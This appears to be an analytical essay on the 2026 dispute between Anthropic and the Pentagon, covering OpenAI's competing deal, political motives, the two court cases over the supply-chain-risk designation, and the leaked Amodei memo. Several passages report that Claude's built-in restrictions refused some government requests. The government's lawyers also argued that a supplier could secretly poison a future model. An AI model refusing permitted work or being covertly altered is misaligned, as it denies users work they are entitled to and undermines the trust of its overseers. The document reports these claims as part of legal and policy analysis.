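The Pentagon was in a hurry because it had come to fear depending on Anthropic. *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'* (Ma, 2026) reports that Emil Michael described this on a podcast a week after the deal. When he heard that Anthropic had asked Palantir about the Venezuela raid, he wondered what would happen if "some guardrail picked up, some refusal happened" in the next operation. He told Hegseth, and the department's leaders realised that they had no alternative to Claude. By his account, he then contacted OpenAI. He said he was "not biased" and wanted every company on "the same exact terms" because he needed redundancy.

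The terms Michael gave OpenAI don't fit this fear well. Altman said the government had agreed to respect refusals by OpenAI's model, which seems to allow exactly what Michael feared. He may have meant only that having several suppliers would make one refusal less dangerous. But the department also seems to have trusted OpenAI to use its safeguards sensibly and to have lost that trust in Anthropic.

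OpenAI trusted the department in return. Katrina Mulligan, who helped explain the deal to staff, had been chief of staff to the secretary of the Army. Altman praised the Pentagon's "deep respect for safety" in his announcement, hours after Hegseth had accused Anthropic of betrayal. According to Goldman, an OpenAI national security official told a staff meeting that afternoon that relations with Anthropic had broken down because Amodei had offended the department's leaders, partly through blog posts that "the department got upset about". If OpenAI believed that explanation, it had less reason to expect the same trouble.

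This difference in trust explains a lot of the disagreement about wording. If you lent a friend your car, you might just ask them to drive sensibly, but you'd want a stranger to sign something about mileage and insurance. Boaz Barak, an OpenAI safety researcher who defended the deal publicly, said people at Anthropic seemed to have "unrealistic expectations for the contract stuff", because a technology company would always depend somewhat on how the Pentagon read the terms. He was right, but that dependence is also a reason to want tighter terms if you don't trust the Pentagon.

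### What OpenAI's employees did

At the Friday meeting, Altman said the government was willing to put OpenAI's red lines in the contract. According to Goldman's source, staff heard that foreign surveillance had been the hardest part of the deal for the leaders, and that there was serious worry about AI surveillance threatening democracy. The leaders also seemed to accept that national security officers can't do their jobs without spying abroad.

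None of this concerned the purchased data on Americans that Amodei had written about the day before. The leaders were apparently discussing a different kind of surveillance with their staff.

OpenAI employees began criticizing the deal almost as soon as it was announced. Leo Gao, who works on keeping powerful models in line with human intentions, wrote on X that OpenAI had agreed to "all lawful purposes" and then added "window dressing". Gao was one of the employees Amodei had just called gullible, yet his criticism was close to what Amodei had written privately. *Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon* (Nolan, 2026) reports that a post against the deal by the researcher Aidan McLaughlin drew nearly 500,000 views. Some staff wanted independent lawyers to read the full contract and report back to worried colleagues.

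Altman, Mulligan and Barak tried to reassure people over the weekend and on Monday. They took questions on X on Saturday night, and The Information reported that they also explained the deal in more detail inside the company. On Monday night OpenAI announced the stronger surveillance terms. Altman told staff that the company "shouldn't have rushed" to get the agreement out on Friday.

The amendment didn't satisfy everyone. Charlie Bullock, the LawAI researcher, welcomed the surveillance wording but pointed out that it didn't address autonomous weapons. On Saturday 7 March Caitlin Kalinowski, a senior robotics engineer, resigned from OpenAI over both issues. She wrote that surveillance without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorisation were "lines that deserved more deliberation than they got". *AI Research chief leaves OpenAI as Altman battles Pentagon fallout* (Bovenizer,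 2026) reported another senior departure that week, but the timing alone doesn't show that the controversy caused it.

More than 30 OpenAI and Google DeepMind employees, including Google's chief scientist Jeff Dean, also filed a brief supporting Anthropic's court challenge to the designation, according to *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* (Nolan, 2026).

This unrest doesn't refute the memo's claim that OpenAI chose its terms to keep employees happy. The company could have tried to placate them and failed, especially in three days.

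The amendment fits the memo's theory better, because OpenAI went back to the Pentagon after its staff complained, which shows that its leaders cared what employees thought. But leaders who sincerely wanted to prevent surveillance would also have gone back once lawyers had pointed out the gap. So staff pressure probably worked, though we can infer very little from the amendment about whether Altman also cared about abuses.

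OpenAI's staff also had influence in a later dispute. Lovely (2026), in *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down*, credits them with making Greg Brockman retreat. Brockman told staff in the autumn that he had no plans for a second large donation to an AI political fund. This makes it more believable that Altman was thinking of his employees in February, but it doesn't support Amodei's contrast between placating employees and preventing abuses. Many of these employees were trying to prevent abuses, so placating them would have meant preventing some abuses too.

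Amodei had little direct evidence of OpenAI's motive. He mostly cited Palantir's offer of a classifier, which is a weak basis for judging why Altman signed.

### Was Altman a peacemaker?

Altman repeatedly and publicly opposed the designation. On Saturday, a day after signing with the Pentagon, he called it "a very bad decision" and said he hoped the department would reverse it. "If we take heat for strongly criticizing it, so be it," he added. OpenAI wrote that, as part of its deal, it had asked the government to try to resolve things with Anthropic. The Information Technology Industry Council, a trade group whose members include OpenAI, Amazon and Nvidia, wrote to the Pentagon to express concern.

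This is good evidence against the idea that Altman wanted Anthropic punished. He had just won a valuable customer and could have kept quiet, but he criticised its leader's decision. According to The New York Times, he had also privately urged Michael before the deal not to use the label.

Altman's messages to staff are harder to interpret. Axios obtained some of his Slack posts, which AInauten News' *Scoop* (2026) dates to between 24 February and 2 March. According to the summary in Briefly's *Scoop*, he found it strange to be working so hard to "save" a rival whose chief executive had, in his view, spent years trying to destroy OpenAI. He also suggested that it might be a good time to work out a classified deal with Michael. The posts show that he described himself as a peacemaker to staff as well as to outsiders. But he was writing to the employees Amodei accused him of placating, so the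 posts can't show that he meant it. What he told Michael is better evidence because no employees were listening.

Altman could have undercut support for Anthropic even if he sincerely wanted to make peace. On Friday night he announced that the Pentagon had agreed to principles that sounded like Anthropic's. Anyone who believed him would wonder why Anthropic had objected so strongly. While OpenAI was asking the government to spare Anthropic, it was also telling the public that Anthropic had taken the wrong approach to safety. Over the weekend, Mulligan and Barak both criticised Anthropic's reliance on contract terms.

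The public mostly took Anthropic's side, as Amodei acknowledged in the memo. The more serious charge is that OpenAI gave away bargaining power. Axios had pointed out on Friday, before the deal, that other leading companies adopting the same red lines could "massively complicate" the Pentagon's effort to replace Claude. OpenAI's decision was unusually important because xAI had already accepted the Pentagon's terms, but its model Grok was not seen as a full substitute.

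Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton School's Accountable AI Lab told Nolan that AI companies could have "closed ranks" but instead let the administration "play them off against one another". An OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" had called the designation "a massive overreaction and a dark precedent". When an X user made the same complaint as Iwry, telling roon that the designation would have been less likely if OpenAI had stood firm, he replied, "this is possible, yes". Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Anthropic Officially, Arbitrarily and Capriciously Designated a Supply Chain Risk*. He thought Altman had been trying to de-escalate but had made things worse by giving up his leverage.

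The order of events supports this only partly. Hegseth threatened the designation on Tuesday, before Altman and Michael had their call, so he was prepared to use it without a deal with OpenAI. But Altman and Michael had a rough framework by Thursday, so the Pentagon knew it had a replacement coming when it cut Anthropic off. The formal designation came several days after OpenAI signed. If OpenAI had refused to sign on Friday night, the department would have faced six months of phasing out Claude with no good substitute ready, and it might have become more willing to compromise.

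It might also have threatened OpenAI. And OpenAI believed that antitrust law barred it from discussing terms with Anthropic, which would have made a coordinated refusal risky. But Altman could have refused by himself or made his signature conditional on the government dropping the designation. He asked for that but signed without getting it.

### Did Anthropic have the same motives?

Anthropic also had employees to keep, customers to impress and a reputation for caring about safety, and its refusal helped with all three. Kahn reported that by Monday 2 March, amid a campaign urging people to switch, Claude had passed ChatGPT to become the most downloaded free app in Apple's App Store. It was Claude's first time at the top. The Information, citing TechCrunch, reported a surge in people uninstalling ChatGPT over the weekend. Hostile chalk graffiti covered the pavement outside OpenAI's San Francisco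 offices, while the graffiti outside Anthropic's was mostly favourable.

These reports show the direction of the reaction but not its size. The Information gave no number for the uninstalls, and an app can top a download chart even if most new users don't stay or pay. The Decoder put Anthropic's annual revenue rate at roughly $19 billion in early March, up from $14 billion a few weeks earlier. About 80% of that revenue came from businesses, and the refusal was about a week old, so the protest can't account for much of the growth.

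In *Anthropic and the Pentagon*, Schneier and Sanders argue that Amodei's stance was "primarily posturing". They write that leading AI models perform so similarly that users prefer the best one to its rivals only about six times in ten. AI companies therefore have to compete on brand, they argue, and being known as the moral supplier could be worth more to Anthropic than the lost contracts. They add that Anthropic knew what working with the Pentagon and Palantir would involve.

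The small size of the contract supports their case. Anthropic's agreement with the Pentagon was worth at most $200 million over two years, or $100 million a year, which is about 0.5% of $19 billion. Giving that up for a weekend of free publicity would be a good trade financially.

But Anthropic was risking more than the contract. When Amodei refused on Thursday, Hegseth had already threatened the designation, and nobody knew how broad it would be. The version Hegseth posted the next day would have cut Anthropic off from Amazon and Google. Some of Anthropic's investors were also unhappy. In the days that followed, Amodei spoke to Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, and venture capital firms looked for contacts in the administration who could help settle the dispute. "It's an ego and diplomacy problem," one person told Reuters. As for Schneier's last point, Anthropic's policy had barred both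 uses from the start, so it isn't clear that the company had agreed to anything it later refused.

Once Amodei had refused in public, giving in became harder. The same Reuters report said he could not capitulate "without alienating a core group of employees and consumers" who had rallied to the company because of his stance. After Thursday, Anthropic faced pressure from its staff, much as OpenAI did, but in the opposite direction. The memo, with its talk of heroes and App Store rankings, was partly an attempt to maintain staff morale.

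The best evidence that Anthropic cared about more than its image is that it wouldn't delete the phrase about bulk data, even though deleting it would, by Amodei's account, have secured a deal. Hardly any customer would have noticed. Anthropic could have signed, announced that the Pentagon had accepted both red lines, and enjoyed most of the same praise without the designation. Amodei also argued with Michael about guardrails when he had no audience to impress, in the private emails that Constantin describes.

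## Did the administration punish Anthropic for withholding praise and money?

There is no good evidence that it did. The administration disliked Anthropic partly for political reasons, and Amodei got most of the underlying facts right. But there is far more support for two other explanations, that Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms and that it criticised the Pentagon in public. A federal judge in California found that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for the criticism. An appeals court in Washington, ruling on a separate designation of the company, found that the refusal was the reason.

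In the memo, as quoted by The Decoder, Amodei gave five reasons why "DoW and the Trump admin do not like us": Anthropic had withheld praise, had not donated, had supported AI regulation, had been candid about problems such as job losses, and had kept its red lines. The last reason is close to the government's own explanation, since keeping the red lines meant refusing the terms. Amodei gave a single list for the White House and the Pentagon, though their complaints were rather different. The White House had been arguing with Anthropic about AI policy for a year, while the Pentagon mostly wanted a contract without restrictions.

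### Donations and praise

The $25 million from Brockman and his wife went to MAGA Inc., according to Sherwood News. MAGA Inc. is a super PAC, which can raise unlimited sums to support a candidate if it doesn't coordinate its spending with him. Altman gave $1 million to Trump's inauguration fund in late 2024, Futurism reports. Amodei wrote that "OpenAI/Greg have donated a lot", which doesn't distinguish the company from its president, but a politician who tracks his donors probably wouldn't care much about the difference.

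Altman had also praised Trump, whom he had harshly criticized in 2016. Days after the inauguration in January 2025, he wrote on X that watching Trump more carefully had "really changed my perspective on him" and that he would be "incredible for the country in many ways". At a White House dinner that September, he thanked Trump for being "such a pro-business, pro-innovation president". Calling this flattery "dictator-style" is an exaggeration, and other technology executives at the table said similar things. The day after the memo became public, Altman said, apparently in response, that it was "bad for society" when companies abandon democratic norms because they dislike who is in power, Fortune reports.

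Anthropic had done more than withhold praise. In 2024 Amodei urged people he knew to vote for Kamala Harris and called Trump a "feudal warlord". He later stopped using two law firms that had made deals with the administration to avoid punishment.

Anthropic was also spending money on politics. In February 2026, about two weeks before the memo, it gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI regulation. Brockman was funding an opposing super PAC, Leading the Future, which opposes state AI laws. Anthropic's donation would have given officials more reason to resent the company than its withholding of money.

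### The earlier quarrel over AI policy

Amodei's claim about regulation is easier to support, because the two sides had fought over it openly since Trump took office.

In spring 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to use a budget bill to stop states from regulating AI for ten years. Anthropic lobbied against the measure, and Amodei called it "far too blunt an instrument" in The New York Times. The Senate removed it. Anthropic then backed a California law that makes large AI developers publish their safety plans. It also wanted tight limits on exports of advanced AI chips, which Chinese companies need to train competitive models. The company opposed an AI agreement with Gulf states in May, and Amodei criticised Trump's approach to chip exports in September. Anthropic had also hired several officials from the Biden administration.

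David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advised Trump on AI and cryptocurrency, was Anthropic's main critic in the White House. The Wall Street Journal reported that officials close to him had examined whether Claude was "woke". In October 2025 Sacks accused the company of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means a company gets rules written to suit itself. For example, a safety test that costs $5 million a year would be a nuisance to Anthropic but could ruin a start-up with ten employees. The accusation doesn't fit the California law very well, because that law mostly applies to the largest developers, including Anthropic.

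Amodei replied in a blog post the same month, disputing "inaccurate claims" about the company and echoing views that Vice President JD Vance had expressed. In December he met Trump officials and senators to try to improve relations.

In May 2025 Amodei warned that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. In the memo he counted such warnings as examples of having "told the truth", though this one was an aggressive forecast. It was awkward for a government that wanted people to welcome AI, but nothing in the court rulings connects it to the Pentagon's decision.

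The White House disliked Anthropic over regulation, but for most of 2025 this didn't stop the rest of the government from buying its products. The Pentagon signed its agreement with Anthropic in July, soon after the fight over state laws. In August the General Services Administration announced a deal to supply Claude to all three branches of government.

### The government's explanation

The government's main argument is that a supplier must not restrict lawful military operations. Emil Michael made this argument in a four-page memorandum dated 2 March, three days after Hegseth announced the designation on X. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California called it the government's entire rationale.

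Michael wrote that Anthropic had become a greater risk in stages. He said it had insisted on terms stricter than the law, then asked for "an approval role in the operational decision chain". During the last weeks of talks, he said, it had acted "in an increasingly hostile manner through the press". Finally, he said, its leaders had questioned a use of Claude during active military operations.

The "approval role" went back to a meeting on 4 December 2025. By Michael's account, Anthropic's leaders said that the department would have to call them in real time if it wanted an exception to a red line. Anthropic may have meant this as a concession, since it offered a way round its own ban. The Pentagon understandably hated the idea, because a ship's captain with ninety seconds to respond to a swarm of drones might first have to reach an executive in San Francisco by phone.

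The government also worried about what Anthropic could do to the model. Anthropic trains Claude to follow principles that the company writes, and people can't read the result line by line as they could ordinary software. In the September appeals ruling, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit majority noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. The majority thought that this, together with the argument over a recent overseas operation, had left the department unsure whether Claude would work when needed.

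Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, filed a brief supporting the government. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argued that the California court had given "too little weight to the operational uncertainty" that arises when an essential supplier reserves control over lawful military uses.

This is a reasonable argument for buying a different model but a weaker one for calling Anthropic a potential saboteur, for reasons Judge Rita Lin gave in the California case. Anthropic can't alter or shut down a model after delivering it to a classified network. The model doesn't change by itself, and the department and its contractors test every new version before using it. The known refusals involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the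 government to fix the problem.

In March, Michael told the court that Anthropic might switch Claude off during an operation. A week later he dropped that claim, and the government's lawyers argued instead that the company might secretly "poison" a future version of Claude.

Any AI company could in theory do that. OpenAI was about to supply a model with safeguards it had designed itself, and Altman said the Pentagon had agreed to respect the model's refusals. If a supplier's influence over its model were enough to justify the label, OpenAI would have qualified too.

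The government's lawyers answered that the difference was trust. They said the department "cannot trust Anthropic to ensure the integrity of its models", and pointed partly to the company's behaviour in the press. This fits the OpenAI official's remark to staff that Amodei's blog posts had upset the department. The remark is weak evidence on its own, because the official was relaying one side's complaints at a competitor's staff meeting. But it matches Michael's memorandum, and both suggest that public criticism bothered the Pentagon more than a lack of praise did.

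Some of the government's conduct is hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage by Anthropic. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, Michael wrote in an email to Amodei about the contract, "I think we are very close here." In April, White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, its new model, and the National Security Agency reportedly began using it.

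### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth used two laws against Anthropic, so the company had to sue in two places.

The California case concerns the 2010 power to exclude suppliers from national security systems, now 10 U.S.C. § 3252. It also covers Trump's order to all federal agencies and Hegseth's order barring contractors from doing business with Anthropic. The Washington case concerns a similar power in the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, 41 U.S.C. § 4713. Companies challenge exclusions under that law directly in the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington.

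Under § 3252, a supply-chain risk must come from "an adversary", while under § 4713 it can come from "any person", including someone who might "otherwise manipulate" a product to deny or disrupt its use. Calling Anthropic an adversary is a stretch, but it is less of one to say that a company manipulates how its product works when it trains a model to refuse certain tasks.

| | California | Washington |
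| --- | --- | --- |
| Law | § 3252 | § 4713 |
| Who can pose the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| Early ruling | 26 March: Lin blocks the government's actions | 8 April: judges leave the exclusion in force |
| Main ruling | 27 August: mostly for Anthropic | 25 September: for the government, 2–1 |
| Why the government acted | Anthropic's public criticism | Anthropic's refusal of the contract term |

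In March Lin described the government's conduct as "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation" and suspended it while the case went on. Her injunction didn't require the Pentagon to keep using Claude. In August she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims, finding that the government had retaliated against the company and given it no chance to respond beforehand, and that Anthropic didn't meet the definition in § 3252.

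She also found the process careless. Pentagon rules call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it while he was negotiating the contract. Hegseth had to explain to Congress which milder measures he had considered, but he discussed none in his letters.

The D.C. Circuit judges were more sympathetic to the government from the start. In April they declined to suspend the exclusion under § 4713. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes them as weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing military procurement during a war. The order applied only while the case continued, but it already described Anthropic's refusal as the impetus for Hegseth's decision, according to the text reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines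 to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026).

At the May hearing, Anthropic's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, argued that the government could simply decline to buy a model that didn't meet its needs, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, both Trump appointees, were unpersuaded and upheld the exclusion in September. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, a George H. W. Bush appointee, dissented.

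### Was it the criticism or the refusal?

In a public statement on 26 February, Amodei refused the Pentagon's terms and criticised them. The administration punished Anthropic the next day, so the timing alone can't show whether the refusal or the criticism provoked the punishment.

The D.C. Circuit majority accepted that the Constitution protects Anthropic's advocacy, but could "discern no causal connection" between that advocacy and the company's exclusion. The majority noted that Anthropic had campaigned for limits on AI since its founding, and the Pentagon had still given it work. The department kept negotiating after Amodei published a long essay in January 2026 calling for safeguards on AI weapons, and acted only when the talks failed. The law professor Eugene Volokh reprints the reasoning in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026).

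Lin drew the opposite conclusion from the same history. The Pentagon had worked under Anthropic's restrictions for about two years, and the private talks over them had stayed polite. Nobody in the department raised a supply-chain risk until the dispute was in the newspapers.

The majority found that the government had previously tolerated Anthropic's advocacy, and Lin found that it had tolerated the company's restrictions. What was new in February was that Anthropic publicly refused a direct demand from Hegseth. The history doesn't show whether the government was reacting to the refusal or the criticism, because the two came together.

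Lin also relied on what officials wrote at the time. Hegseth complained of "arrogance", "sanctimonious rhetoric" and "corporate virtue-signaling". Trump and Hegseth both accused Anthropic of trying to "strong-arm" the military. Lin took this to mean public pressure, since the company had been courteous in private and had offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. The D.C. Circuit majority replied that such rhetoric "seldom provides a sound basis" for judging whether the government acted lawfully. They thought Hegseth's post was really about the contract, and near the top of the post he did demand access to Claude for "every LAWFUL purpose".

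The majority went too far in finding no causal connection. Michael had listed Anthropic's behaviour in the press among his reasons in the document meant to justify the designation.

One of Lin's arguments is also weak. She inferred that Anthropic couldn't have escaped punishment by signing, because the government's lawyers had said they feared the company might secretly alter Claude whatever its contract said. But Hegseth had told Amodei on 24 February that the designation would follow if he did not sign, and it is hard to believe that Hegseth would have gone ahead with it if Amodei had given in.

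The refusal probably triggered the punishment, and the public criticism probably made it harsher. If Anthropic had refused quietly, it could still have lost its Pentagon work, and the government says it would have made the same risk assessment. But a disagreement about military contracts doesn't explain why Trump barred NASA and the Treasury from using Claude, or why Hegseth told contractors to stop all business with the company. The government's lawyers later conceded that Hegseth had no legal basis for his order to contractors. The D.C. Circuit didn't have to explain these broader measures, because it was reviewing only the narrower exclusion under § 4713.

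### Where the cases stand

Henderson dissented because she thought § 4713 didn't authorise the exclusion, so she didn't decide the question of retaliation. Of the four judges who have ruled, one found retaliation, two did not and one gave no view.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. In its petition, summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argues that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of "hostility or bad motive". The company also says that Hegseth skipped the notice Congress required. The law allows him to delay notice in an emergency, and the majority was satisfied that he had told Anthropic promptly. In its earlier brief, Anthropic (2026) said that it got the letter on 4 March but the formal determination only on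 19 March, more than two weeks after Hegseth signed it.

Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its reading. He thinks Congress's own words show it had different threats in mind.

The request was still pending in mid-November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to grant it because the court has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018, though that is a small sample. Until the court decides, the exclusion remains in force, and the Pentagon says it has stopped using Anthropic's products.

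### What evidence is there about praise and money?

Neither court found that Anthropic was punished for failing to praise Trump or donate to him. Lin's finding of retaliation concerned the company's statements about AI and the military. She didn't rule on Anthropic's separate argument that the government had discriminated against its viewpoint.

The memo did come up in the California case, but the government was the party relying on it. Michael cited The Information's article in a declaration on 17 March, as evidence for his side. Lin summarised the memo, including the claim that the Pentagon disfavoured Anthropic for not supporting Trump, and gave it little weight. The article had appeared the day after Hegseth signed the designation, and nothing suggested that officials knew of the memo when he did. (Her summary also settles whom Amodei accused of "straight up lies". It was "a lot of OpenAI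 and DoW messaging".)

Some circumstantial evidence supports Amodei's theory. Trump's post called Anthropic's people "Leftwing nut jobs", and Hegseth wanted to replace Claude with "a better and more patriotic service". Both men clearly saw the company as a political opponent, not just a supplier with an unsuitable contract. OpenAI, whose president had given $25 million, got a deal the same night, with some terms that Amodei says the Pentagon had refused him.

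In court, Lin also asked the government's lawyer whether ending a contract solely to stop public criticism of the president would violate the First Amendment, and he was "reticent to offer" a yes or no. His response suggests that the government wanted to keep the option of punishing critics, but it doesn't show that anyone punished Anthropic for its attitude to Trump.

By Amodei's account, Anthropic had never given Trump praise or money, yet it still got its Pentagon agreement in July 2025. This counts against the theory, because something else must have changed before the government turned against Anthropic in February 2026.

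Elon Musk's case supports the same conclusion. He spent more than $250 million helping to elect Trump, then fell out with him publicly in June 2025, and Trump threatened to cancel his companies' government contracts. The next month the Pentagon gave xAI the same kind of agreement it gave Anthropic. Because Musk had spent so much, his case is weak evidence about donations, but it shows that a company could get Pentagon work while its owner was insulting the president.

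A missing donation could still have affected how severely the administration reacted. Suppose a restaurant owner lets a regular customer off an unpaid bill but calls the police on a stranger. Both customers gave him a reason to be angry, but he treated them differently because he was friends with one. Amodei's list makes most sense as a similar claim, that Anthropic gave the government a reason to act and had no friends in the White House to talk Trump out of it.

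The court records can't rule this out. Apart from one contractor's report and the social media posts themselves, every document the government produced to support the designation dates from 2 March or later. So the record contains almost nothing about how Trump reached his decision on 27 February, and he wasn't a party to the case. If he or his aides talked about donations that week, those documents wouldn't show it.

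Amodei didn't offer any such evidence either. In the published passages, he doesn't mention an official who asked for money or complained about a lack of praise. He had spent months dealing with Michael and may have known things he didn't write down, but he seems to have inferred what he confidently called "the real reasons" from OpenAI's better treatment. OpenAI had also accepted "all lawful purposes", which could also explain that treatment. To separate the two explanations, you would need a company that had donated to Trump and praised him but still refused the clause, and none of Anthropic's main rivals did.

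## What did the leak change, and what did Amodei take back?

The leak probably ended a negotiation between Anthropic and the Pentagon that had come close to a deal. It didn't cause Hegseth to designate the company, because he had signed the papers the day before. Amodei apologised for the memo's tone but didn't withdraw any particular claim about OpenAI or Trump.

### From the conference to the apology

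By Tuesday 3 March, Amodei sounded very different from his Friday night memo. He told investors at a Morgan Stanley technology conference in San Francisco that Anthropic and the department had "much more in common than we have differences", according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO*, which is based on audio of the event. He said the two sides were still talking, to reach "some agreement that works for us and works for them". On Friday he had told CBS that the designation was "retaliatory and punitive". A source told CBS that Anthropic's executives had since expressed regret to Pentagon officials over the misunderstanding about the company's role in military action.

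The Pentagon was negotiating too. On Wednesday morning Michael sent Amodei an email saying "we are very close here", which Judge Lin later counted against the government. *Anthropic vs DoW 6 The Court Rules* reproduces the email, in which Michael wrote that he had managed to remove the word "unlawful" from a section on bulk collection, roughly restoring Anthropic's wording from the night before. In return he wanted one change, replacing "only as permitted under" with "in accordance with". He called these significant concessions and added that he was "running out of time".

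The Information published the memo 17 minutes later, according to the journalist Roger Parloff. Lin's ruling puts the email in the morning, while Mowshowitz puts the leak in the afternoon. Both could be right if the email's timestamp is in California time.

That same Wednesday Anthropic received two letters from Hegseth, both dated 3 March, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Each invoked one of the two laws he was using against the company. It is unclear what time they arrived.

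At 10:59 a.m. Eastern time on Thursday, Bloomberg's *Anthropic Reopens Talks with Pentagon After AI Safety Feud* (2026) reported that Amodei was negotiating with Michael again. This was probably already out of date, since Mowshowitz dates the renewed talks to Wednesday morning and describes Thursday morning as a scramble to contain the damage from the memo. He puts the first report of a formal designation at about 1 p.m. Bloomberg's *Pentagon Notifies Anthropic It’s Deemed Firm a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026), timestamped 5:58 p.m., quoted a senior defence official as saying that the designation was "effective immediately".

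Amodei published his apology that evening, roughly 30 hours after the leak. He wrote that Anthropic "had been having productive conversations" with the department over the previous several days. Michael then posted on X that he wanted "to end all speculation" and that there was no active negotiation with Anthropic, Nolan reported.

### Did the memo push the administration to go ahead?

On Friday 6 March Albergotti reported that the leak had done serious harm. He wrote that the White House had been working on a way to de-escalate so that the military could keep using Claude. Then the memo came out. The administration was furious, according to people he didn't name, and the memo "egged them on" to carry out the threatened designation.

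The dates rule out the simplest version of this story.

| Date | The designation | The memo and the talks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 27 February | Hegseth announces it on X | Amodei writes the memo |
| 2 March | Michael completes the risk memorandum | |
| 3 March | Hegseth signs it | Amodei tells investors that talks continue |
| 4 March | Anthropic receives the letters | Michael writes that a deal is "very close"; The Information publishes the memo |
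| 5 March | The Pentagon confirms it publicly | Amodei apologises; Michael says there are no talks |

If officials first read the memo on Wednesday, it can't have led Hegseth to sign on Tuesday. They might have heard of it earlier, since Amodei had sent it to more than 2,000 people and reporters usually ask for comment before they publish. But Michael probably didn't know on Tuesday what Amodei had written about the department, because he emailed Amodei on Wednesday to say they were nearly there. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California also found nothing to suggest that officials knew of the memo when Hegseth signed.

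The dates come from the government. Michael's memorandum was originally undated, and he gave the date as 2 March in a sworn declaration after Lin asked when he had finished it. She accepted that date.

A weaker version of the claim could still be true. Hegseth may have signed the letters and then held them back while Michael tried to get a deal, which would fit Michael's remark about running out of time. The leak could then have prompted someone to send them, or led the White House to stop restraining Hegseth. But if Anthropic already had the letters when The Information published, the leak could have affected only what came afterwards, such as the public confirmation and the end of the talks.

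It's also possible that the Pentagon had always meant to designate Anthropic first and negotiate about lifting the label later. If so, officials did not need to be provoked into making the designation. Michael told the court that the continuing discussions did not undermine the designation, and said the department would consider any information from Anthropic that might justify changing it.

People following events that week could easily have got the order wrong. The Pentagon confirmed the designation the day after the leak, and Mowshowitz wrote at the time that less than 24 hours had passed between them. Hegseth had made the determination on 3 March, but the government disclosed this only after Anthropic sued. Albergotti's sources may have been right that officials were angry but wrong about what the anger caused.

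On the All-In podcast that Friday, Michael gave a different reason for the designation. In the passage Albergotti quotes, he said Boeing was welcome to use Claude to build commercial jets but not fighter jets, because "I don't trust what the outputs may be". He was complaining about the policy preferences Anthropic builds into its model. He did not cite the memo in court until eleven days later.

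### What the leak cost Anthropic

Michael went from describing the talks as "very close" to saying there was "no active negotiation" in about a day and a half, and the leak is the best explanation. The designation could have ended the talks instead, but Michael had written the memorandum justifying it and kept negotiating anyway. Axios reported on Thursday that Amodei's memo had put the negotiations in jeopardy, and Mowshowitz, who is much more sympathetic to Anthropic, also wrote that it had disrupted them.

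The deal may not have been as close as Michael thought. His concession on the word "unlawful" was real, because a ban on unlawful bulk collection would not have covered data that the Pentagon could lawfully buy. Removing the word potentially extended the ban to those purchases, which worried Amodei. But the change Michael wanted in return might have undone some of this. If a contract allows something "only as permitted under" the law, a lawyer has to find a law that permits it. If the contract says "in accordance with" the law, the lawyer can argue that it's enough that no law forbids it. The second test is much easier to meet for purchases of phone location data, which the Defense Intelligence Agency thought it could make without a warrant.

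The email doesn't include the rest of the clause, so this is only one plausible reading. But it would explain why the two sides might have failed to agree even though their wording differed by only a few words.

Hegseth could also have rejected whatever the negotiators produced. Three weeks later, a source familiar with his thinking said in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) that there was nothing to talk about unless Anthropic accepted "any lawful use". Other people at Anthropic or advising Amodei believed they had been very close to a deal. Anthropic probably lost a fair chance of an agreement because of the leak, though an agreement was far from certain.

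The leak doesn't seem to have made the designation broader. Hegseth's post of 27 February had told military contractors to stop all business with Anthropic. The letters he signed on 3 March were much narrower, and Amodei pointed out on Thursday that the vast majority of customers could carry on as before. Microsoft's lawyers reached the same conclusion, and the company kept Claude available to customers other than the Department of War. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser in the Trump White House, warned against calling this a retreat. He argued that the government was using its full power under the statute and that only Hegseth's earlier threat made the result look mild.

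Anthropic told the court that within days of the threat, customers had delayed deals worth hundreds of millions of dollars and more than a hundred business customers had contacted it with worries. It blamed the government's actions, most of which came before the memo leaked.

### What Amodei apologised for

Amodei apologised in the seventh paragraph of a nine-paragraph statement about the designation. He first said he had written the post within a few hours of three announcements on "a difficult day for the company". Then he wrote, "I apologize for the tone of the post."

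The next sentence is "It does not reflect my careful or considered views." This could mean that Amodei had changed his mind, or that he still thought roughly the same but would have put it better. He had described OpenAI's messaging as "straight up lies", and he didn't say that it had been honest after all, so Altman couldn't tell from this whether Amodei still thought OpenAI had lied.

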